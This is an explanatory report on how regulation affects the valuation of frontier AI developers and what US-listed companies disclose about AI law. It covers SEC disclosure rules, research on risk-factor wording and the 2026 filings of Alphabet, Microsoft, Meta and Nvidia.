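# Regulatory Risk in the Valuations and Investor Disclosures of Frontier AI Companies

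## What is regulatory risk, and how does it reach the value of an AI company?

Regulatory risk is the chance that a law, order or enforcement action changes what a company will earn, in either direction. It affects every large company, but it affects frontier developers differently because legislators are still writing most of their rules and investors have already paid for profits that lie years ahead. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic priced the shares in its November 2026 public offering at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Such a price depends on forecasts of earnings, and a new law can change those forecasts long before the company spends anything to comply.

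In standard finance theory a company is worth the cash that its owners can expect from it, with later cash counting for less than earlier cash:

V = Σ E(CFₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here V is the value today and E(CFₜ) is the expected cash flow in year t (the cash left after costs, taxes and investment). The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents.

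"Expected" here means weighted by probability. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a bill will become law, and the law would destroy 30% of a company's value. They should mark the shares down by about 3% before the bill passes. The 30% is the company's exposure, the share of its value that would change if the rule took effect. AI companies often have a large exposure to bills that will probably fail and little exposure to laws already in force.

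### From a rule to a change in value

Compliance costs are the most ordinary way regulation affects a company's value. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), for example, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and pay a share of the regulator's expenses. Compliance requires lawyers, security staff and probably outside assessors, but the cost depends little on the company's sales. It would be hard to detect in the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

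Fines under the new state laws are small too. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is two millionths of Anthropic's valuation. The potential loss from a lawsuit is harder to bound, because a court can order changes to a product as well as payment. Nor do states need an AI statute to sue, since they had laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices decades before companies sold chatbots. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. The core allegation, according to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), is that OpenAI broke these laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe.

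A rule can also hold a product back or take it off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. The draft would also put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had listed a milder measure among the risks to Anthropic's share sale: a possible executive order requiring developers to share new models with the government before release.

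A rule can stop a company from selling its product in one place or for one use without banning the product altogether. An export control, which is a government restriction on supplying a product or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, can close a whole country to a seller. Other rules are much narrower, such as Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI challenged the ban in federal court and that the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI. The European Union has also legislated against such apps, according to a June press release from the European Parliament, *AI Act* (2026). The loss from any of these rules depends on the closed market's share of the company's revenue and on whether other governments copy the rule.

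Slower development is different because it reduces sales of future models, and a high valuation already includes those sales. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reported on 13 November that four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to freeze frontier development altogether. The loss from a freeze would be smaller than the lost sales, since the companies would also stop paying to train the next model. A freeze that applied equally to every developer might even benefit whichever one was ahead when it began.

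Rules can also change r, the discount rate in the formula's denominator. Investors demand a risk premium, an extra return, for holding a risk they cannot diversify away. A lawsuit against one developer adds little risk of this kind, because an investor who owns shares in all the developers may gain on the rivals what they lose on the defendant. A law that would hurt the whole industry is harder to diversify away, especially when AI companies make up a large part of the stock market. If investors come to see such a law as a lasting threat, they may demand a higher return and so pay less for the same expected cash flows.

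Regulatory change can also raise a company's value. Business customers may buy more readily from a developer that publishes its safety assessments under penalty of law. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could replace several sets of rules with one and save developers some work. For example, a developer currently has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California and will have 72 hours to report it to New York.

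Regulation can also keep rivals out, if small companies cannot afford to comply. Critics of AI regulation often make this argument, but it applies poorly to current state laws. California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small rivals face lighter ones. The argument would apply much better to a law that required every developer to get approval before releasing a model.

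In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, according to Axios. The proposal would leave the companies' cash flows unchanged but halve existing shareholders' claim on earnings.

### Why a delay can cost more than a fine

Suppose a company has one new model. It expects the model to bring in $1 billion of cash in the first year and twice as much each year after that, until a newer generation makes the model worthless at the end of year five. The discount rate is 10%.

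| Case | Cash flow by year ($bn) | Value today ($bn) | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 21.0 | – |
| $1bn fine in year one | 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 20.1 | 0.9 |
| One-year delay, model still obsolete after year five | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| One-year delay, model obsolete a year later as well | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 19.1 | 1.9 |
| Discount rate rises to 12% | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 19.5 | 1.5 |

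The fine wipes out the first year's cash and costs the company about 4% of the model's value. A one-year delay can cost 52%, as much as a fine of about $12 billion. The company is idle in what would have been its poorest year, but growth also starts a year late, so it never reaches the $16 billion year. Growth accounts for much of the loss. A product worth the same $21 billion but with level sales would lose only about $5 billion from the same delay.

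The result also depends heavily on when the model becomes obsolete. If a regulator stops one company while its rivals continue, that date doesn't change, and the larger loss is the better estimate. If a rule delays every developer for the same review, the next generation also arrives later, and the loss falls to $1.9 billion, which is still twice the fine. Two rules that each impose a one-year delay can therefore differ more than fivefold in cost, depending on whether they apply to one company or to all developers.

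### The rules investors watch

As of early December 2026 six rules or proposals matter most to the valuation of frontier developers.

- The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Most of it has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October.
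- California's SB 53 makes developers of advanced models report catastrophic risks, adopt public safety measures and protect whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
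- President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold federal grants. It remains mostly a threat: ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication by mid-June that the White House had sued a state or held back money.
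- US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department has tightened and loosened them several times since then.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI of superhuman ability and pause advanced development. It has not become law, as the magazine Reason reported in November.

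The European postponement helps frontier developers less than it may seem to, because it applies to rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and many of those uses belong to the developers' customers. The chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the developers' own core product, has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on schedule a year later. For companies that did gain time, delaying a fixed expense by sixteen months (from August 2026 to December 2027) reduces its present value by only about 12% at a 10% discount rate. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU mainly gained time for itself. Investors could still reasonably hope for a further postponement, because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on which the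 high-risk rules depend and had published only one standard by October 2026.

In the United States, the direction of policy differs between the federal government and the states, which have kept legislating despite the executive order. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and its bill added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. The order exempts state laws on child safety and some other subjects. Its legal footing is also weak because only Congress can override state laws, as KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) points out. The Justice Department's August filing for xAI is a more concrete step, but it concerned a ban on one kind of image tool, not the frontier laws.

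The Senate draft that would pre-empt state AI laws would also let the federal government block a model. On the arithmetic above, a developer could lose overall, because it would shed reporting duties that cost it little and take on a small chance of a very expensive delay. The size of that chance would depend on the wording of the final text and on who applied it.

### Which companies the public record covers

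Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, the S-1, which contains the prospectus. Once the shares trade, anyone can compare their price before and after a piece of news. Private companies don't routinely publish either document, and their valuations change only when they raise money or let employees sell shares, events that may be months apart.

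Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have the longest records, with many years of annual reports and daily share prices, but most of their income comes from advertising, which limits their usefulness as evidence. A law that halved the value of Google's AI models might move Alphabet's shares by only a few per cent, and other news on an ordinary day could hide that change. SpaceX, listed since June 2026, has a similar problem because its balance sheet combines xAI with its rocket and satellite businesses.

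Anthropic is the closest to a pure case, but its shares have almost no trading history. They began trading on 19 November 2026 and had traded on eleven days by 4 December. California's law, New York's law, the executive order, the European amendments and the introduction of the superintelligence bill all came before trading began, so no Anthropic share price exists for any of them. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios suggested that some investors might discount the shares for that reason, and such a discount would be hard to distinguish from a discount for regulatory risk.

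OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have to infer its exposure to regulatory risk from funding rounds, the terms its investors negotiate, and listed companies whose businesses are tied to it. Microsoft is a large shareholder, and Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on. Neither trains models as its main business, but both file 10-Ks and have decades of share prices.

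## What must companies tell investors about regulation, and how much do they reveal?

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about regulation that could materially affect them, but they rarely have to say how much it would cost. These duties come from Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the descriptive parts of filings such as the 10-K and the S-1. According to *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, the SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for companies. A frontier developer therefore discloses its exposure to AI law under the same general provisions as companies in other industries.

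### What Regulation S-K requires

Item 105 requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky, known as risk factors. The requirement began in 1964 as SEC guidance for sellers of "speculative" securities, became a rule for all offerings in 1982 and spread to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. A company must explain how each risk affects it, but doesn't have to estimate how likely the risk is or what it would cost.

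Item 101, which governs the description of the business, requires a company to disclose the material effects that complying with government regulations may have on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. Before 2020 this part of the rule covered only environmental law, and the one figure it specifically requires is still planned spending on environmental control facilities. A developer that expects large bills for safety audits can describe them without giving a figure.

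Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, the section in which executives explain the financial results. They must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. This is the most demanding of the duties because executives must consider how a regulation affects the company's finances. It applies to gains as well as losses, so executives who expected pre-emption to raise earnings materially would have to disclose that.

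Companies disclose specific figures mostly for disputes that have already begun. Item 103 requires them to describe material lawsuits, including proceedings they know a government is contemplating, although they can leave out a claim for damages worth less than 10% of their current assets. Accounting standards require a company to book a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, but a bill still in committee meets neither condition.

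### When is a law that has not passed material?

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. SEC Chair Paul Atkins repeated that standard for AI in March 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude for the company.

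The balance resembles the expected-value calculation behind a share price. A bill with a 1% chance of passing that would destroy 80% of a developer's value has an expected cost of 0.8% of that value, or $12 billion at Anthropic's offering price. A reasonable shareholder could consider such a bill important even though it will almost certainly fail.

Courts have never set a formula with a cut-off for this balance. Accountants often start from 5% of income when they judge whether an error in the accounts is material, though SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone. A 5% cut-off for expected losses would oddly treat any bill with less than a 5% chance of passing as immaterial, however destructive the bill. When in doubt, lawyers usually add a warning, because an unnecessary one does almost no harm.

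Item 303 works differently. The SEC's 2010 guidance on climate legislation set out two steps for a pending bill. First, management must assume that the bill will become law unless it concludes that this is not reasonably likely. Second, it must disclose the matter unless it concludes that the law would not be reasonably likely to have a material effect.

Item 303 would not require companies to discuss most AI legislation, because executives could reasonably judge it either unlikely to pass or too minor to matter. If they decided that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass, they would owe investors no analysis of it, however much it would affect the company. New York's RAISE Act has passed, but its direct costs are too small to matter to the largest developers. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models is harder to assess. If executives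 couldn't conclude that it was unlikely to pass, they would have to assume that it would and consider how a blocked model would affect revenue. Outsiders would struggle to challenge their judgement either way, because little is known about how such a power would work.

### Why companies publish many warnings and few figures

If bad regulatory news lowers a company's share price, shareholders may sue, claiming that executives hid the danger. The company's lawyers will point to the risk factors in its filings. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can dismiss claims about an optimistic forecast if the company published specific enough warnings alongside it. In 1995, Congress added a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that a company identifies as such and accompanies with meaningful cautionary language.

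SEC Chair Atkins doubts that risk factors are written for investors. As a commissioner in 2005, he supported extending them to annual reports and expected two or three pages on what worried management. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he said they have become "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He pointed out that Item 105 already discourages generic risks. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the section by requiring a summary whenever it ran past fifteen pages. Many companies kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

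A company that leaves a regulation out of its 10-K takes less legal risk than one might expect. The leading Supreme Court decision, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), concerned a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The United Nations' shipping agency had adopted the limit to apply from 2020, which would make high-sulphur oil hard to sell. A Macquarie subsidiary stored that oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. Its shares fell by about 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage. The Court held unanimously that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if Item 303 required the disclosure. They can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what the company left out. The SEC can still penalise pure omissions, but it brings far fewer cases than shareholders could.

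A company selling shares to the public for the first time has less protection. Buyers can sue if the company omitted required facts from the S-1, and they don't have to prove that it intended to deceive them. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, according to a summary of the statute on the website PolicyRisk. Estimating what a law would cost is therefore legally riskier in a prospectus than in a later 10-K. Anthropic and SpaceX both wrote their prospectuses under these rules, which encourage companies to list risks fully and discourage forecasts.

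Figures are also rare in 10-Ks, which the safe harbour does cover, so it can't explain why they are rare there. One reason is that the rules don't require them. An estimate for a pending bill would also go out of date with each amendment. And a published figure would probably cause trouble, because legislators could quote a low one as proof that the industry can afford the rule, while a high one would alarm shareholders.

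### When a hypothetical warning misleads

A risk warning can itself be a half-truth. In March 2018, Alphabet discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Shareholders who later sued alleged that executives had received an internal memo warning that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny. Alphabet nevertheless told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described privacy failures as possibilities, had not materially changed. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled in 2021 that such wording could mislead investors if the risk had already materialised. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

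The same court went further in 2023 in a case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned in its 10-K for 2016 that improper access to users' data could damage its business. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data, though the scandal that hurt its shares came more than a year later. The court let the claim proceed because Facebook had described the misuse as hypothetical, even though the misuse had not yet damaged its business. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and then dismissed it without a ruling.

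Both decisions only let lawsuits proceed; neither court found that the company had committed fraud. Other courts have been more lenient toward companies. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit held that investors cannot read a warning about what may happen as a statement about what has already happened. But most frontier developers are based in California, so their lawyers have to plan for the Ninth Circuit. A defendant in the nonprofits' November suit would take an obvious risk by later warning only that it "could" face a suit to freeze development.

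The rulings encourage companies to say when a risk has already materialised, without quantifying it. For example, "regulators may investigate us" becomes "regulators have investigated us and may do so again". This small change is informative because lawyers seldom admit that a risk has materialised unless it has.

### The SEC's position in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has resisted calls for special rules on AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors but can't bind the agency, voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" between companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under its recommendation, companies would have had to define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it and report its material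 effects on their operations and customers.

Atkins had argued against the idea at the same meeting. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) said that investors can rely on the existing rules and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda were also sceptical, and Gunderson Dettmer considered the current commission unlikely to act. Without the proposal, investors lose little information about regulatory risk, because the committee wanted to know how companies use AI and its proposal would have revealed little about the cost of AI law. The draft, excerpted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), would have put the guidance under existing provisions that included Items 101 and 303 but not Item 105, which covers risk factors.

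Reform of the risk factors themselves would matter more. In January 2026 the SEC opened a review of all of Regulation S-K, with comments due by 13 April (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In his February speech Atkins floated two ideas. The first was that the SEC or the company would publish a standing list of risks common to most businesses, which annual reports would refer to instead of repeating. His examples of such risks included US legislative and regulatory developments. The second was a new safe harbour for companies that fail to disclose the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies.

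Either reform could remove a lot of routine text about AI law from the filings of retailers and banks. Frontier developers would have a weaker case for leaving it out, because California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies and so are not risks common to most businesses. If the reforms worked as intended, the remaining warnings would be more informative because fewer companies would give them.

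The rules have not changed so far. The law firm Hunton predicted in September 2026 that a wider proposal on Regulation S-K was coming, possibly covering risk factors. The SEC's 13 November proposal covers executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). A separate proposal from May would let large newly listed companies avoid some of the fuller disclosure rules for up to five years. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) named SpaceX among the companies that could benefit.

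The SEC's enforcement staff have taken a firmer tone. Enforcement director David Woodcock told Reuters that the agency is examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where companies do not disclose material risks accurately (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 30 October). The review, however, arose from worry about an investment bubble fed by circular deals among AI companies. Before that, the SEC's main concern was "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do. Pursuing a company for understating its exposure to AI law would be a new kind of case for the SEC.

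### What 30,000 annual reports contain

Four researchers at Maastricht University conducted the largest study of AI warnings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). They collected more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found about 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. They checked 385 random matches, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed, so the true totals are probably somewhat higher.

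| Reporting year | Companies that mention AI anywhere in the 10-K | AI sentences per filing that mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 18.9% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 9.3 |

The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the rise coming after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share that mentioned AI in the description of their business grew more slowly over the same period, from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of companies warned about AI without describing it as part of their business, while only 7% described it as part of their business without warning about it. Warnings rose sharply in real estate, banking, pharmaceuticals and electric services.

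Those companies may well face real dangers from AI, such as fraud or new competitors. But lawyers copying one another's precautions would also produce this pattern. A property company loses nothing by including a warning, and it might look careless without one if its competitors have all added theirs.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages of 50 companies by hand to learn what the warnings were about. They chose the ten largest American technology companies (including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia), 20 companies at random, and 20 that first mentioned AI in 2024 and only as a risk. This gave them 495 sentences, 444 of which described a risk. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, with multiple labels allowed. The societal label covered harms such as discrimination, misuse and system failures. The researchers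 agreed on the legal label 90% of the time, and agreement remained high after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

In every group, filings averaged more sentences about legal risk than about any other kind. The technology companies averaged 17 legal sentences per filing, 11 competitive, eight societal and two reputational, while the random group averaged eight, six, four and one, respectively. The ranking is more reliable than the averages themselves. The 20 companies that mentioned AI only as a risk reportedly averaged nine legal sentences each, or 180 in total, but the whole group supplied only about 109 sentences of any kind. The averages may count sub-labels, or leave out companies that scored zero.

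The legal category is also broader than regulation. It includes lawsuits and intellectual property disputes as well as compliance costs and uncertainty about new laws, and those disputes may be the larger worry for a company that trains models on other people's writing. The researchers collected the filings on 1 April 2025, nearly six months before California enacted SB 53, so their results show how companies wrote about AI law when the EU AI Act was the main example.

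Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, warned, for example, that the Act may bring "additional compliance burdens, higher administrative costs and significant penalties". It gave no amount, although the Act caps fines at published percentages of worldwide turnover. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found broad, generic wording in all three groups, but this was an impression from reading, as they did not measure boilerplate systematically. They also noticed that the technology companies tended to attribute societal harms to other people's misuse of AI, and that no company in the sample mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, which are the subject of the California and New York laws.

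One proposal is to adopt targeted disclosure rules like those the SEC adopted for cybersecurity in 2023. After the SEC issued earlier guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, but researchers still disagree about whether their disclosures improved.

Legal warnings about AI have continued to increase in more recent 10-Ks, according to a report by the data provider Intelligize that Morrison (2026) describes. Some companies now also report AI lawsuits under Item 103, which requires them to describe the particular case.

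### Does the text tell investors anything?

Most of the evidence is about risk factors in general rather than regulatory risk in particular. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risk write more about it and give the most space to the kinds of risk they actually face. They also found that share prices reflected this information. This is evidence that risk factors are not pure boilerplate, though a company may write a long section because of risks that investors already know about.

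In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted risk-related words in 10-Ks and compared each company's filing with its previous one. Where the count rose, share prices became more volatile and trading increased around and after the filing. The link was weaker where a company's wording differed from that of others in its industry. If the same holds for warnings about AI law, similar warnings from many companies may lead investors to see more risk in the whole sector while doing little to show them which developer is most exposed.

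Specific risk disclosures seem to help investors and analysts. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often companies named particular people, places, dates and amounts. The market reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details, and analysts assessed the companies' risk better. A warning that names the RAISE Act and the product it covers should therefore be more useful to investors than one about "evolving AI regulation".

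*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that rewrote their reports from one year to the next later earned lower returns than those that repeated the old text, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely moved when the filings appeared, which suggests that few investors had compared the two versions. The data end in 2014, and software can now compare thousands of filings in minutes, so the advantage of comparing them has probably shrunk.

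Loughran and McDonald found in 2013 that companies whose S-1 prospectuses used more uncertain language had larger first-day price jumps and more volatile shares, according to the review of earlier work by Basnet, Elias and colleagues in *Analyzing the market’s reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*. Such language may make a company harder for investors to value, but companies that are already hard to value may equally have more uncertainty to describe.

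Basnet and colleagues sorted by hand each mention of AI in the business descriptions of 10-Ks from 2005 to 2018. The companies were in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the American stock market. About 60% of the mentions set out a concrete plan for using the technology. These plans raised a company's market value relative to its assets, especially the first time they appeared, while vague or irrelevant mentions had no effect. When a company offered no concrete plan but its competitors did, its valuation fell.

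The paper interprets the effect as causal. But the companies with concrete plans also increased their research spending and patenting around the same time, so investors may have been responding more to the strategy than to its description. Either way, years before ChatGPT, investors seem to have distinguished companies with concrete plans from those that were following a fashion.

None of these studies isolates passages about AI law, so applying them to regulatory risk takes some judgement. A first warning about AI regulation shows that the company's lawyers considered the subject worth covering. It doesn't show how likely management thinks the risk is, and a competitor's filing may have prompted it more than the company's own plans did. The absence of a warning, particularly from a 10-K, doesn't show that a company is safe.

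When the wording of a risk factor changes from "could" to "has," a real event has usually occurred. A rule that moves from the risk factors into management's discussion of results has probably met the two-step test of Item 303, which means that executives could not rule out that the rule would arrive or that its effect would be material. The cost of a law that has not passed will seldom appear in either section, so investors have to work it out from the bill and the company's accounts.

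## What do Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia say about AI law?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia all warn investors that AI law could hurt their business, but none of them gives a figure. They differ in which laws they name and in how they expect to lose money. Alphabet describes the laws in the most detail but says little about the damage. Nvidia gives the clearest explanation of how AI rules could reduce its sales, though it names only one statute.

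The warnings date from different points in 2026. Meta filed its 10-K for 2025 on 29 January, and Alphabet and Nvidia filed their 10-Ks on 5 February and 25 February respectively. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its latest 10-K is about five months newer. Companies can also revise their risk factors in a quarterly report, the 10-Q. Alphabet did so in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, and in July Meta (2026) referred investors to the risk factors in its 10-Q of 30 April.

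### Which laws do the companies name?

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* contains about 240 words on AI law. The company names the EU AI Act and highlights its transparency, safety and copyright duties for general-purpose models. It also names New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 (by its formal title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). It lists six other countries that have passed or are considering AI rules, and counts more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. It also mentions the White House's preference for deregulation, citing an earlier executive order and the AI Action Plan. The passage omits President Trump's order against state AI laws, which he signed eight weeks before Alphabet filed.

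Microsoft covers AI law in about 100 words and names only the EU AI Act. It otherwise lists subjects that governments are regulating, including frontier model safety, digital replicas and AI companions. Nvidia also names only the EU Act in its *2026 Annual Report*, which contains its 10-K. It adds that new state laws took effect on 1 January 2026, without naming them. California's SB 53 and a Texas AI law both took effect that day, so readers can't tell which laws Nvidia means.

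Meta, too, names only the EU Act in its warnings about AI. In April, it gave the Act as an example of the general legal frameworks that governments were considering, although the Act had been in force since August 2024. Elsewhere in the same risk factors, Meta listed the Act among the requirements it was working to meet, so its lawyers clearly knew that the Act was law. The outdated wording fits early 2024 and probably survives from a filing of that time. It carries little legal risk, despite the Ninth Circuit's rulings on hypothetical warnings, because anyone can look up whether the Act is in force.

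Detailed warnings also go out of date. Alphabet and Nvidia told investors that the Act would become fully applicable after a two-year transition, though Alphabet qualified this with "generally". The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Microsoft gave no dates, so the postponement didn't make its warning outdated. Specific risk factors seem to help investors, as Hope, Hu and Lu found, but companies have to keep updating them.

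### What harm do they expect?

Of the four companies, Nvidia best explains how AI rules could affect its revenue. Its *2026 Annual Report* warns that the EU Act and state laws may affect its own ability to "train, deploy, or release AI models". It adds that AI rules could raise its customers' costs, delay or halt new systems that use Nvidia's chips, and reduce the number of new companies entering the market.

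The customers matter more, because Nvidia earns most of its money by selling them hardware. In the year to January 2026, two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its $215.9 billion revenue (Nvidia, 2026), or about $78 billion between them. Nvidia warns that most of its sales are made through purchase orders that customers can generally cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. A rule that stopped a few large data-centre projects could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales quickly, even if it did not regulate chips.

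Nvidia's worry about new entrants also shows that one rule can affect two AI companies in opposite ways. A rule that keeps new companies out protects an established developer from competition but deprives Nvidia of potential customers.

Microsoft warns that AI law could "increase costs or restrict opportunity". It says the EU Act may raise its costs or affect how it provides AI models and services in Europe. It also warns that governments may restrict the development, deployment or availability of advanced models, or cross-border access to them, for safety, cybersecurity or national security reasons. Of the four companies, Microsoft comes closest to describing the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models, which could be one of the costliest rules for a developer.

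In its passage on AI law, Alphabet names only "monetary penalties or other regulatory actions" as possible harms. It mentions the RAISE Act but does not connect it to Gemini, its main family of models, or to any other product. The passage covers legislation at length but gives almost no information about which part of Alphabet's income depends on it. Alphabet also describes broader harms, such as less useful products and limits on what it can offer, but it attributes them to six kinds of law together.

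Meta expects to spend money adapting to new legal frameworks and may have to adjust its offerings in some places if the rules differ between countries. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), members of Congress and state attorneys general have already made inquiries about its AI and chatbots. Regulators can make these inquiries without an AI statute because, Meta says, they are applying older laws on consumer protection, product liability and data protection to AI.

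| Company and date of text | AI laws it names | Harm it expects from AI law | A more concrete warning about another kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February 2026 | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Penalties and other regulatory action | Competition: remedies if it loses antitrust suits over search and advertising |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | EU AI Act | Higher costs, effects on AI services in Europe, restrictions on advanced models | Tax: a US claim for $28.9 billion |
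| Meta, April 2026 | EU AI Act | Cost of adapting, changed offerings in some countries, legal liability | Privacy and competition: less effective advertising in Europe |
| Nvidia, February 2026 | EU AI Act, unnamed state laws | Limits on its own models, higher costs for customers, delayed or halted systems, fewer customers | Trade: export controls on its chips |

None of the four predicts that AI law will force it out of a market, though Microsoft's and Nvidia's warnings are broad enough to include this possibility. Meta stopped showing news to Canadian users after Canada passed a law, unrelated to AI, that could have made it pay publishers. It also warns that it might be unable to offer several of its most important products in Europe if a court struck down the agreement that lets it send personal data to the United States.

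### How far can AI law be separated from other rules?

Investors can usually tell AI law apart from other laws in these companies' disclosures, but they can only partly tell which laws cause which harms. Alphabet lists AI as one of six areas of regulation, alongside competition, privacy, copyright, content moderation and consumer protection. It introduces the list by warning that new laws "have resulted in" less useful products, altered business models and substantial costs. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms do business, could account for most of these effects. Investors can't tell from Alphabet's wording whether AI law has contributed to them.

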